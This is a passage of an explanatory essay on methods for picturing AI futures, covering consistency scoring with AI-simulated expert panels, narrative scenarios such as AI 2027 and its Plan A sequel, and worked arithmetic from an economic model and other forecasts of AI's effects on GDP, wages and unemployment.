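The arithmetic is easy to check, but the result depends heavily on the scores. Suppose another expert thinks strict rules would sharply reduce adoption and changes the score for that effect from −1 to −3. Support for high adoption in the repaired future then drops from +1 to −1, so that future is no longer consistent. Only the slow, loose, low-adoption future remains consistent, which means that changing one score has eliminated every future with fast progress.

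The method also needs many judgements. In Ross and Ross's proposal for AI-simulated expert panels, the system has 15 factors with three states each, which makes over 14 million combinations and requires 1,890 separate scores. Few human experts would agree to provide that many, so Ross and Ross had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts who argue with one another before agreeing on each score. The transcripts of the simulated workshops total more than 250,000 words, and a reader can look up the reasoning behind any score.

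The panel also stated its confidence in each score. A computer then ran the system 10,000 times, changing the scores at random, with larger changes to those the panel was less sure of. The standard deviation was 0.2 points for scores with the highest confidence and 1.5 for those with the lowest. In the invented example, the fast-progress future fails once the effect of strict rules on adoption drops below −2. If the expert's best guess is −1 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the errors follow a normal distribution, it fails in about a quarter of runs. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it almost never fails.

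Ross and Ross tried the procedure on Germany's energy transition up to 2050, not on the future of AI, and their paper has not yet been peer-reviewed. A second simulated panel, with ten characters such as "Industry" and "Civil Society", compared four paths and chose one that reaches net-zero emissions. This choice is weak evidence about Germany because the panel's instructions were to prefer paths that reach net zero by 2050. The trial shows that a language model can carry out the whole procedure and produce numbers that an energy model could use. Ross and Ross don't compare the language model's scores with those of a human panel, which would be the more important test.

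All five simulated experts are also the same model, so they are likely to share its mistakes. If the model overrates the power of regulation, all five experts will too, and random variation around the agreed scores won't correct for that. Ross and Ross mention that different AI models could play the experts, which might help a little. Using this method for AI scenarios would also be odd, because a language model would be supplying the judgements about how language models will affect society.

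Even if the scores were perfect, a consistent scenario might not make a believable story. Ross and Ross warn that states can fit together arithmetically and still be hard to justify in a narrative. The calculation shows which combinations of states could last, but someone still has to explain how the world would reach them.

### Writing one path forward in time

In a chronological scenario, the writer starts from the present, repeatedly asks what happens next, and has to explain every step. The best-known AI example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over more and more of the work of building their successors.

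*AI 2027* was meant as a prediction. The AI Futures Project announcement describes the story as a best guess, informed by trends, war games, expert feedback and earlier forecasting successes. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that they did not mix recommendations into the prediction and hoped the events would not happen. The story has two endings. The second was harder to write because they wanted a good outcome and had to reach it from a difficult starting point, so it is partly problem-solving and not a forecast in quite the same sense.

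The story comes with research supplements on when advanced AI will arrive, how fast it will then improve, how much computing power will be available and how well companies can guard their systems. These let a reader check some of the story's numbers. For example, at one point AI makes algorithmic progress four times faster, but overall AI progress only about twice as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that about half of past progress came from better algorithms and the other half from more computing power. If algorithmic progress becomes four times faster and the contribution from computing power doesn't change, the average speedup is (4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2.5, so "about twice" is slightly conservative.

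The title invites a misunderstanding about dates. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the story shows "something like our mode", and their median date for artificial general intelligence was somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year, while the median has half the probability on each side of it. Consider an invented forecaster with these probabilities:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
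|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| Later or never | 43%, with no single year above 8% | 100% |

Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks there is an 80% chance that it won't happen then. Her median is 2030, when the running total passes 50%. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape, because an event could be decades away but can't happen before today. A storyteller who has to pick one year can reasonably pick the most likely one, but a government deciding when to be ready would do better to look at the whole table.

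The argument for writing in this much detail is that it exposes gaps a summary would hide. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from the group's next scenario. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development, but realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. A policy paper could have recommended "a verified pause" without anyone noticing that the technology was missing.

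At each step, the group also asks whether every actor has already done what best serves its interests. If a country in the story passes up an obvious advantage, the writer has to explain why. This check catches a lot of wishful thinking, though it can make politics look too orderly. One reader objected that leaders often act out of ego or on a whim.

The method's main weakness is that a story presents firm beliefs and arbitrary choices in the same tone. In *AI 2027*, the American government funds OpenBrain through a particular type of contract. A footnote, which most readers will skip, explains that Kokotajlo and Lifland were not at all confident about this and chose something specific to be concrete. AI Futures Project acknowledges that a narrator can hardly write that the government nationalises the industry "with 38% probability". It also warns that a best guess may still be unlikely.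 Every added detail makes the complete story less probable, even when it makes the story more convincing.

The assumptions in a single path also depend on each other. If investment in AI collapsed for two years, chip factories, research and government policy would all develop differently from the story, and the reader would have to work out how much of the rest still held. CFG's ten endings give at least some indication of this. The group's remedy is to write more scenarios with different starting conditions, which is expensive when each one takes a team many months.

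### Describing a future to aim for

Some scenario writers ask what future would be worth having and what it would take to get there. How likely that future is matters less for this purpose. A town's plan for a new railway station isn't wrong just because the station has a 10% chance of approval.

*Two new AI futures mapped out* introduced AI Pathways, a 2025 project by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial technology. The project describes two possible worlds in 2035. In the "Tool AI" pathway, people develop powerful systems that assist them but have little ability to act on their own. In the "d/acc" pathway, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, many independent groups drive progress, with an emphasis on technologies that protect people. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the scenarios, interviewing experts and revising the texts over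 several rounds of comments. According to the institute, people often mentioned both futures but had rarely worked out what they would look like in practice.

The project also put questions about milestones in each pathway on Metaculus, which is a useful way to combine a hopeful story with forecasts. Suppose a pathway depends on hospitals requiring a doctor's approval for every AI diagnosis, and forecasters give that a 10% chance. Supporters can learn from the low forecast where they have work to do, even though it doesn't refute their goal. The $5,000 in prize money went to the eight people who wrote the best comments, so it rewarded good arguments more than accurate forecasts.

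Tool AI requires somebody to forgo a profit. CFG considers the lack of reliable autonomy a key limit on AI's economic impact, so a company that supplies reliable autonomy stands to gain a great deal. The pathway therefore needs laws, liability rules or customers that make autonomous systems less attractive. Expert support doesn't settle whether it will get them. The project found that nearly every expert interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. But someone replying for the project explained to a reader of its announcement that most saw this as a temporary arrangement and might have answered differently about a permanent one.

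In July 2026, the AI Futures Project moved from predicting to recommending with *AI 2040*. It sets out "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is built around this policy, whereas the British scenarios leave policy out so that officials can add their own. The two governments make a deal that each can verify. Around 2035, according to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, they almost completely halt increases in AI's cognitive abilities, when AI matches top human experts at nearly all tasks. The extra years are meant for safety research, before people hand over control to AI systems they have good reason to trust.

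Daily life would still change quickly in this slowdown. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s and describes economic growth as "roughly doubling every year". According to a footnote in the plan, as one reader quotes it, the group's economic model has world GDP rising about 200-fold during the 2030s, which works out at about 70% a year. So the economy itself, rather than its growth rate, comes close to doubling annually. Even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches only 15%.

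A reader might therefore reject the whole plan because its economics seem absurd. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks the plan would survive much smaller economic effects in the medium term. If he is right, critics should judge the treaty separately from the growth figures. He also defends the story's unlikely events by pointing out that a future without any would be even less likely. That justifies including some surprises, but it doesn't show that these are the right ones. For example, if ten independent surprises each have a 10% chance, there is a 65% chance that at least one will happen, but any particular one is still unlikely.

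The plan depends more heavily on the assumption that AI development requires huge data centres, which are hard to hide and therefore easier for governments to police. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers might find a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and that the plan should therefore restrict the sharing of research. Supporters replied that the plan already includes major efforts to slow such discoveries, and that most of these discoveries depend on large-scale computing anyway. Kokotajlo was open to tighter restrictions if they had political support, but worried that they would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. The disagreement depends on how far AI research can advance without large experiments, which is an empirical question that writing a more detailed story can't answer.

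Another reader questioned the politics. He read the plan as assuming that by 2028 American leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view that AI policy is inseparable from rivalry with China. He doubted this, and asked why a government so alarmed wouldn't take over the AI companies. A forecaster could assign a probability to each of these conditions, but the story includes them without one.

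The group's best reply is that other proposals have the same gaps, but theirs are harder to see. In a postscript quoted in Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, it asks critics to compare the plan with real alternatives, not with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody faces hard choices. That is fair, and critics could argue about data centres and politics only because the plan was specific enough to attack. But the group's own standard requires more than specificity. Its essay on scenario scrutiny compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which is a reason to consider the bid but not to award the contract. The group also wants policies to work in many other plausible worlds. For Plan A, one such world is a 2033 in which a small laboratory trains a dangerous system without a data centre that inspectors could find.

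## How does a causal economic model turn a scenario into numbers?

An economic model requires assumptions that a story about AI "transforming office work" can leave out: how much of the work AI can do, how often firms use it, how much they save each time, and whether workers stay involved. Korinek and colleagues express these assumptions as a few numbers, then use equations to calculate GDP, wages and unemployment in the United States up to 2030.

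The economists' employer, the Anthropic Institute, has an interest in the subject because it is part of Anthropic, which sells the Claude AI models. Some of the inputs come from data on how people use Claude, and the economists also used Claude as a research and writing assistant. *Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek's slides for a Bank of England talk, lists the University of Virginia as Korinek's first affiliation. Eighteen outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, commented on a draft. Nobody asked them to endorse the conclusions, according to *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's public web page about the model.

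### Tasks and the five inputs

The model treats every job as a bundle of tasks. In Anthropic's example, a nurse draws blood, charts vital signs, orders supplies and bathes patients. AI can't bathe a patient, but it might take over the ordering entirely and help draft discharge instructions. Korinek and colleagues call a single performance of a task an "instance", so if the task is reviewing contracts, reviewing one particular contract is an instance. The distinction lets them separate what AI can do from how often people use it.

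They also divide workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62.4% of American workers. Everyone else, from builders to cooks, does work that AI doesn't directly affect. The division is coarse. Healthcare practitioners, including registered nurses, fall into the cognitive group, yet Anthropic's page names nursing as a job that displaced office workers might move into.

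Five inputs describe AI in each scenario:

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m*: share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, weighted by the wages paid for them | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| *d*: diffusion, the share of instances of those tasks for which people actually use AI | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| *a*: productivity gain each time, in logarithms | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
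| Share of those instances that AI performs alone instead of helping a worker | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New human tasks created for each task automated | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

Multiplying *m* by *d* gives 4%, 12% or 30% as the share of today's human work that AI performs or assists with in 2030. The gains in the third row are logarithms, so a gain of 0.30 makes the work about 35% more productive, 0.45 makes it about 57% more productive, and 0.80 more than doubles its productivity.

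### The productivity rule

According to Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, a percentage saving in one activity raises the productivity of the whole economy by that saving multiplied by the activity's share of total spending. If contract review accounts for 2% of spending and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce everything it did before with about 0.2% fewer resources. The theorem holds for small changes in an economy with efficient markets.

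To apply it to the substantial scenario, take $100 of national income. Labour receives $60 of it. AI affects 30% of labour's tasks, worth $18, and firms use AI for 40% of those, worth $7.20. The cost of that work falls by 0.45 in logarithms, and 7.20 × 0.45 = $3.24, or about 3% of national income. The general rule is

gain in total factor productivity (TFP) ≈ labour share × *m* × *d* × *a*

For the three scenarios, this gives

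- Modest: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.007
- Substantial: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.032
- Extreme: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.144

The rule doesn't include the share of work that AI performs alone. A law firm that halves the cost of reviewing a contract saves the same amount whether a lawyer uses AI to do it in half the time or software does it alone, though automation affects who receives the saving.

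The rule would be exact if a task kept the same share of total spending as it became cheaper, but Korinek and colleagues assume that its share shrinks. They set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily the economy replaces one kind of task with another when prices change, at 0.5. At that value, tasks mostly complement one another. For example, a firm that can review contracts at half the price has little reason to review twice as many unless it also signs more deals. AI therefore improves tasks that make up a shrinking share of total spending. The exact gain in the substantial scenario is 0.029, and their formula for the extreme scenario gives about 0.122 instead of 0.144.

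Because the rule multiplies its inputs, moderate differences grow quickly. No input in it is even twice as large in the extreme scenario as in the substantial one, but the productivity gain is more than four times as large. One low input can also cancel out a high one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reports that Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who leads the institute, expects AI to improve very fast but to spread "more slowly" than most people assume. Suppose AI reaches the extreme scenario's capability while diffusion and the gain per use stay at their modest values. The gain is then

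0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.018

which is little more than half the gain in the substantial scenario. None of the three published scenarios has this combination, because capability, diffusion and the gain all rise together from one scenario to the next.

### Why GDP rises by more than productivity

In every scenario, GDP grows by more than twice as much as TFP:

| In 2030, compared with no AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
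|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

The rest of the growth comes from extra capital. When a firm automates a task, it pays for computers and software instead of wages. This raises demand for capital and the return on it, so investors supply more.

Growth accounting shows how the pieces fit together in the substantial scenario. Capital receives about 42% of income on average over the period, so 13.8% more capital raises GDP by about 5.6%. TFP adds 3.1%, and higher unemployment takes away about 0.5%:

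1.056 × 1.031 × 0.995 = 1.083

This matches the published figure of 8.3%.

The scenario would require about $19 trillion a year on top of normal investment between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, while the whole American economy produces about $31 trillion a year. Korinek and colleagues assume a capital stock worth about 3.5 times annual GDP, and Axios gives their projection of 2030 GDP without AI as $33.6 trillion, so the capital stock without AI would be about $117 trillion. Increasing it by 56.3% would mean adding $66 trillion over about three and a half years.

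The equations allow this because they don't model saving decisions or specify how much of the money comes from abroad. Their only rule for the supply of capital is that the capital stock rises by 3% for every 1% increase in the price of renting capital. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that this is a larger response than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but argue that firms can build computing capacity in a year or two and finance it on world markets. That is a fair argument for a response somewhat above the historical one, but hardly for $66 trillion. If the capital stock rises by only 1% for each 1% increase in the rental price, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21.3% higher instead of 32.4%, and even that requires a third more capital.

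### Who receives the gain

The productivity gain has to go to workers or to owners of capital. In the substantial scenario, the exact gain is 0.029. The rental price of capital rises by 0.045 in logarithms, and capital starts with 40% of income, so its owners take 0.4 × 0.045 = 0.018. That leaves 0.011 for workers, who start with 60% of income. Dividing 0.011 by 0.6 gives a wage increase of about 1.9%. If investors supplied unlimited capital at the old rental price, owners of capital would take none of the gain and wages would rise by more than 5%.

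The supply of capital can even determine whether AI raises or lowers wages. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9.7% above its no-AI level with the standard supply rule, 30.1% above it with unlimited capital, and 9.2% below it when capital responds one for one. The last figure is worth taking seriously because the standard rule requires so much investment.

The fall in the labour share from 60% to 45% takes a few steps to reproduce. Capital starts with $40 of every $100 of income. AI automates 27% of labour's tasks (90% of the 30% for which people use AI), for which employers used to pay $16.20 in wages. These tasks now cost less than half as much, but with an elasticity of 0.5 their share of spending falls by only a third, to about $10.90. That money now goes to capital, bringing its share to $50.90. Capital also becomes about 16% more expensive to rent, but firms cut their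 use of it by a smaller percentage, so its share rises by a further 7.7%, to $54.80. Workers keep the remaining $45.20.

In the extreme scenario, labour gets three quarters of its old share of an economy that is a third larger, so workers' total pay is only 0.5% higher than it would have been without AI. The average wage rises by 9.7%, but it covers only people with jobs, and about 8% fewer people have one. Anthropic states on its page that average wages rise in all three scenarios. That is true of people still in work, but in the extreme scenario almost all of the increase comes from leaving out those who lost their jobs.

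The economy could afford to compensate people who lose income. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring cognitive workers' income in the extreme scenario would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. They add that no government has ever responded to technological change on this scale.

A less impressive AI could be harder to deal with. In one variant, capability, diffusion and gain stay as they are in the substantial scenario, but AI performs 90% of its work alone and creates no new tasks, and changing occupation is as hard as in the extreme scenario. Capital responds one for one. GDP still rises by 7.2%, but compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of that increase, because AI has replaced many workers without saving much money on each task.

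### How displaced workers become unemployed

Lower demand for cognitive workers can reduce their pay or their employment. If wages fell immediately to whatever level kept everyone employed, hardly anybody would lose a job, but the pay cut would be brutal. Korinek and colleagues assume instead that half the gap between the actual wage and that level remains after a year. They also report what happens in the extreme scenario under other assumptions:

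| Share of the wage gap left after a year | Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | Unemployment among cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −42.2% | 2.6% |
| 50% (used in the scenarios) | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| 75% | −2.9% | 21.7% |
| 90% | +2.8% | 24.0% |

The widely reported unemployment figure of nearly one in five therefore depends on a number economists disagree about. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, which suggests a value near 90%, but the pay of new recruits adjusts quickly, which suggests a lower one. Korinek and colleagues chose 50% because people tend to accept pay cuts after a large and visible shock, as many did in 2009 and 2020.

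People who lose cognitive jobs can look for work in the other group, where demand is rising, but the model puts them at a disadvantage. In normal times, an unemployed office worker applying there counts as 0.17 of a candidate from that group. This figure comes from survey data on job changes. Among people who found work after a cognitive job, 19% moved to the other group, and among people who found work after a job in the other group, 11% moved to cognitive work. The odds of switching are 19/81 = 0.23 and 11/89 = 0.12, and the square root of their product is 0.17. Multiplying the odds cancels out differences in how quickly each group was hiring, which leaves only the difficulty of switching groups.

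The substantial scenario reduces the figure to 0.08 and the extreme scenario to 0.04. Past job changes partly support this. Managers and professionals cross much less often than sales and office staff, and a figure based only on managers and professionals would be about 0.09. Korinek and colleagues also assume that crossing becomes harder when many people try at once, but they have no data on this because AI has not yet displaced workers in large numbers.

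In the extreme scenario, cognitive jobs equal to about 13% of the labour force disappear by 2030. Other occupations add jobs for about 5%, so the remaining 8% join the 3.8% who are unemployed in normal times. The shortage of people able to move from cognitive work into other occupations also raises pay in those occupations by 34%.

Losing a cognitive job is different from being unemployed, but journalists can easily confuse the two. The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) opens by reporting that more than one in five white-collar workers could be unemployed within four years. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by 21.5%, but some of those workers find other jobs. The unemployment rate is 17.9%, as the article later explains.

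### Measured and assumed inputs

Economists call setting a model's parameters from data "calibration". Korinek and colleagues calibrate the present fairly thoroughly, but for 2030 they mostly have to choose:

| Input | Evidence | How they set the scenario values |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 0.14 in mid-2026, from data on the use of Claude at work | Assumed for 2030, within published ratings of which tasks AI could do |
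| Diffusion | 0.10 in mid-2026, a judgement based on Census Bureau surveys | Assumed for 2030 |
| Gain per use | 0.30 to 0.45, based on field trials and leading firms | Assumed: no growth in the modest scenario, a rise to 0.80 in the extreme one |
| Share AI performs alone | About half of Claude chats, and three quarters of use through other software | 0.50, 0.75 or 0.90 throughout |
| New human tasks | About half as many as automated tasks in 1987–2017 | 0.50 from history, then 0.25 and 0 by assumption |

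Even the present-day values require a lot of judgement. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, or 32% if larger employers are given more weight. Korinek and colleagues set diffusion at 10% because those firms used AI for only some tasks, and only some of the time.

All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with people using AI for 1.4% of the economy's work (0.14 × 0.10). By 2030 that share is roughly 3 times as large in the modest scenario, 9 times in the substantial one and 21 times in the extreme one. Current evidence can't show which multiple is right, and the scenarios hardly differ until after 2027. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how rapidly AI improves and spreads.

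The starting value for tasks affected also measures something slightly different from the 2030 values. The 2026 value counts only tasks for which people already use Claude to a significant extent, while the 2030 values draw on ratings of what AI could feasibly do. Some of the increase from 0.14 to 0.50 may reflect this change of definition. This matters most for growth rates, because a lower starting value means faster growth to reach the same 2030 level. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15% in the last twelve months and by 40% over the whole three and a half years from mid-2026, an average of about 10% a year.

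Even the labour share is uncertain. Korinek and colleagues use 60%, which they call the conventional value for the United States. Axios reports that the share fell to a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026. The two figures may be based on different definitions, but using 53% would reduce the first-order productivity gain in the substantial scenario from 0.032 to 0.029.

### What the public's answers imply

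Korinek and colleagues also applied the model to public opinion. In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults about AI's capabilities and use, but not about GDP or unemployment. The researchers converted the answers into inputs and used the model to calculate the economic outcomes that would follow.

For capability, respondents chose when AI would do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional: writing routine emails, bookkeeping for a small business, preparing a tax return, negotiating a routine contract, building and maintaining a software product, conducting a publishable scientific study, running an online business without employees, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. 75% expected AI to write routine emails at that level by 2030, and 39% expected it to make a Nobel-level discovery by then. Another 40% thought it would never make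 such a discovery.

The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight. The researchers let all eight tasks stand for 95% of cognitive work, which itself makes up 62% of all work, so

*m* = 6/8 × 0.95 × 0.62 = 0.44

The other questions were more direct. The median respondent thought people would use AI for 40% of what it could do, and that AI would cut the time for a suitable task by about a third, a log gain of 0.44. The answers put the share of work that AI performs alone at 47%. A displaced worker would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, versus three for an ordinary job search. The researchers convert these two durations to a search figure of 0.17 × 3/8 = 0.064.

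The median outcome is close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% above its no-AI level and unemployment at 4.6%. But the middle half of responses imply GDP gains anywhere from 3% to 19%, and according to Anthropic, about 10% of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario.

The introduction to the paper describes feeding the median answers into the model. The published results come from a different procedure, in which the researchers ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions and then took the median of the outcomes. These procedures can give very different results. Consider three invented respondents who all expect AI to manage six tasks:

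| Respondent | Use of AI (*d*) | Gain (*a*) | Implied TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana expects people to use AI for nearly everything it can do, but to save no time | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben expects moderate use, with tasks taking half the time | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.067 |
| Cara expects hardly any use, with tasks taking a quarter of the time | 0.05 | 1.39 | 0.018 |

The median answers are 0.37 and 0.69, which together imply a gain of 0.067. But the median of the three outcomes is only 0.018. Ana and Cara each have one high answer and one low one, and the low one keeps their result small. Taking the medians first hides this because it treats the typical respondent as moderate on both questions.

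Something similar may explain why Anthropic's page puts the typical respondent's GDP gain at 10%, while the paper puts it at 8.6%. Entering the five median answers into the model's equations gives a gain of nearly 11% before accounting for unemployment, which would lower it to around 10%. The page's figure may therefore be based on the median answers.

The conversion from words to parameters is more doubtful than the arithmetic. Each of the eight tasks counts for about 12% of cognitive work, so a Nobel-winning discovery counts as much as routine email. The survey also asked employed people what share of their own working hours went to tasks that AI would be able to do by 2030. The median answer among cognitive workers was 27%, compared with the 71% of cognitive work implied by six tasks out of eight. Using 27% would reduce *m* from 0.44 to 0.17, below even the modest scenario, and would reduce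 the first-order productivity gain from the median answers from 0.046 to 0.018. The choice of question affects the result more than most of the economics does. People may know their own jobs better than the work of contract lawyers, or they may underestimate how replaceable they are, and the survey doesn't show which.

The productivity question also asked how long a task takes with today's AI, but the researchers used the answers as the gain in 2030. Respondents who expected AI to save far more time by then couldn't say so. The wording of the options matters too, because the median fell almost exactly on the boundary between "a little less time" (0.22) and "about half the time" (0.69). The reported 0.44 is interpolated between these two values and was not an option respondents could choose.

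Finally, the researchers took every input from the substantial scenario that the survey didn't cover, such as the supply of capital and the number of new tasks. This makes it less surprising that the results resemble that scenario. The survey shows that many Americans hold beliefs about AI that, under these assumptions, imply a noticeable but familiar kind of economic change, not that they expect 8.6% more GDP.

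### What the model leaves out

The absence of robots protects everyone outside cognitive work. Builders and electricians gain in the extreme scenario because demand for their work rises and machines can't do it. Rapid progress in robotics would raise output further, but it could also remove the jobs that displaced office workers are expected to move into.

The model also assumes that someone buys everything the economy produces. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers' total pay falls by 31% and income from capital rises by 81%. If investors spend less of their extra income than the workers would have spent, firms could lose sales and lay off more people. The equations can't produce that spiral or a financial crisis. However, several reviewers pointed out that the model also ignores the demand created by building data centres, which would boost the economy for a while.

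Differences among workers matter mostly for estimating how much hardship workers face. The model makes it hard to change careers, but everyone in a group earns the same wage, so a laid-off analyst who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full pay. Studies of past layoffs that Korinek and colleagues cite find that displaced workers typically earn 10% to 20% less in their new jobs, and that those who change occupation lose the most.

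According to Anthropic, some reviewers questioned whether the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. That depends partly on the elasticity of substitution. Suppose AI helps accountants work faster, with a log gain of 0.45. At an elasticity of 0.5, cheaper accounting raises demand by only half as much as AI reduces the labour needed, so employers want about 20% fewer accountants. At an elasticity of 1.5, demand rises by more than the labour saved, and employers want about 25% more. Published estimates of the elasticity are both below and above one. A high elasticity wouldn't save jobs that AI performs entirely alone, though, and in the extreme scenario AI does 90% of its work that way.

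Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment. Ben Moll, who commented on the draft and whose research underlies the capital rule, has since publicly dismissed forecasts of double-digit growth within the next decade. Nolan lists five conditions that he thinks an AI growth explosion would need: automation spreads far faster than in the past, people keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap, total demand absorbs the extra output, no major AI-related cyber incidents damage trust and investment, and AI starts improving itself through automated research. Korinek and colleagues assume the fast spread in their extreme scenario and leave out cyber incidents and any shortage of demand.

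According to Anthropic's page, the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI, but the model's equations don't include that process. Its effects enter only through the high values chosen for 2030. In the model, AI increases research by raising GDP, without changing the share of GDP that goes to research. By 2030, this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6%, even in the extreme scenario, and the new ideas never make AI more capable. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of AI's effect through research a likely lower bound. Models in which AI research leads to better AI can produce much faster growth.

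## Why do economic models disagree about the same AI?

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise American total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulation in which growth becomes infinite within six years.

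Most estimates lie in between. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a draft comparison, collects fourteen of them, including those by Acemoglu, by Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD, by Aghion and Bunel, and by Korinek and Suh. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates a world economy in which investment in computing power lets AI take over more and more tasks. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two extreme futures for an advanced economy. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, it can replace workers and researchers, and companies can make as many copies of it as their computers can run.

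| Model | Place and period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | United States, ten years | About 0.07 points of extra TFP growth a year |
| Filippucci and colleagues (2024) | United States, ten years | 0.25 to 0.6 points of extra TFP growth a year |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | Ten years | 0.68 points of extra TFP growth a year from a task-based calculation, or 0.8 to 1.3 points of productivity growth from historical comparisons |
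| Sytsma, Tool World (2025) | Advanced economy, 2025–2045 | GDP growth of 2.0% a year |
| Sytsma, Agent World (2025) | The same | GDP growth of 5.8% a year on average across simulations, with a median of 4.6% |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | Full automation within 20 years | GDP growth of about 18% a year, and wages about 85% lower |
| Epoch AI, GATE (2025) | World, while automation is under way | GDP growth of 2 to 20 times the usual 3% or so |
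| Davidson and colleagues (2026) | After AI takes over all software research | Infinite growth within six years |

The first three rows give additions to productivity growth, while the rest give the growth of the whole economy. The productivity figures also depend on the measure used. Filippucci and colleagues estimate that AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to TFP growth, but 0.4 to 0.9 points to growth in output per unit of labour, because more productive firms also buy more equipment. These differences in measurement can't explain much of the gap, however. Ten years of growth at 18% would make an economy about five times as large, while the gain Acemoglu estimates would make it less than 1% larger than it would be without AI.

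The models also assume different AI capabilities. Acemoglu estimated that AI could profitably do less than 5% of tasks within a decade, while Korinek and Suh assumed that it would eventually do all of them. Using the same capabilities in every model would remove only some of the disagreement, because the models also differ in how an economy responds to a given AI.

### The same formula with different inputs

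Acemoglu used the productivity rule based on Hulten's theorem, which Korinek and colleagues later used too. In his estimate, AI could affect 20% of tasks, firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, and each automated task would cost 27% less in labour. If workers receive 60% of national income, the gain is

0.6 × 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 = 0.0075

or about 0.75%, close to his published 0.71%. The modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues has almost the same gain, but the economy gets there by 2030.

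Aghion and Bunel used the same kind of formula with their own reading of the evidence and got roughly ten times Acemoglu's result. The formula multiplies three estimates about AI, so making each a little over twice as large is enough to produce that gap, without a radically different view of AI.

Aghion and Bunel base their higher figures on history. If AI matches the arrival of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, annual productivity growth rises by 1.3 percentage points, and if it matches the American digital boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, by 0.8. The results of their two methods may be closer than they look. Aghion and Bunel multiply a TFP gain by about 1.5 to convert it into output per worker, which raises the other method's estimate from 0.68 to about 1.0, in the middle of the historical range.

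Many institutions on Cunningham's list expect small effects, but they didn't all reach that conclusion independently. The European Central Bank and IMF estimates use Acemoglu's framework, and in their basic set-up the IMF economists also kept his three inputs almost unchanged. They spread the gain over five years instead of ten, which by itself doubles the annual figure. The Penn Wharton Budget Model takes its 23% from the same study as Acemoglu. If that figure is too low, several of the forecasts are too low as well.

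Better inputs wouldn't fully close the gap between the models' results. Suppose AI can do every task that people do, firms always use it, and it halves the cost of each task. The same rule gives 0.6 × 1 × 1 × 0.69 = 0.41 in logarithms, or a productivity gain of about 50%. Spread over ten years, that is a little over 4% a year. Extra capital would add to the gain, and the rule is only approximate for changes this large, but nothing in it makes growth continue after the ten years. In GATE, by contrast, the economy spends part of its extra output on more AI, which produces more output in turn.

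### Bottlenecks

Imagine an economy that consists of paperwork and repairs in equal parts, with half the workers in each. The elasticity of substitution is 0.5, so people can't easily make do with more of one and less of the other. Epoch AI uses a standard formula for combining tasks, and at this elasticity it becomes

output = 1 ÷ (½ × 1/paperwork + ½ × 1/repairs)

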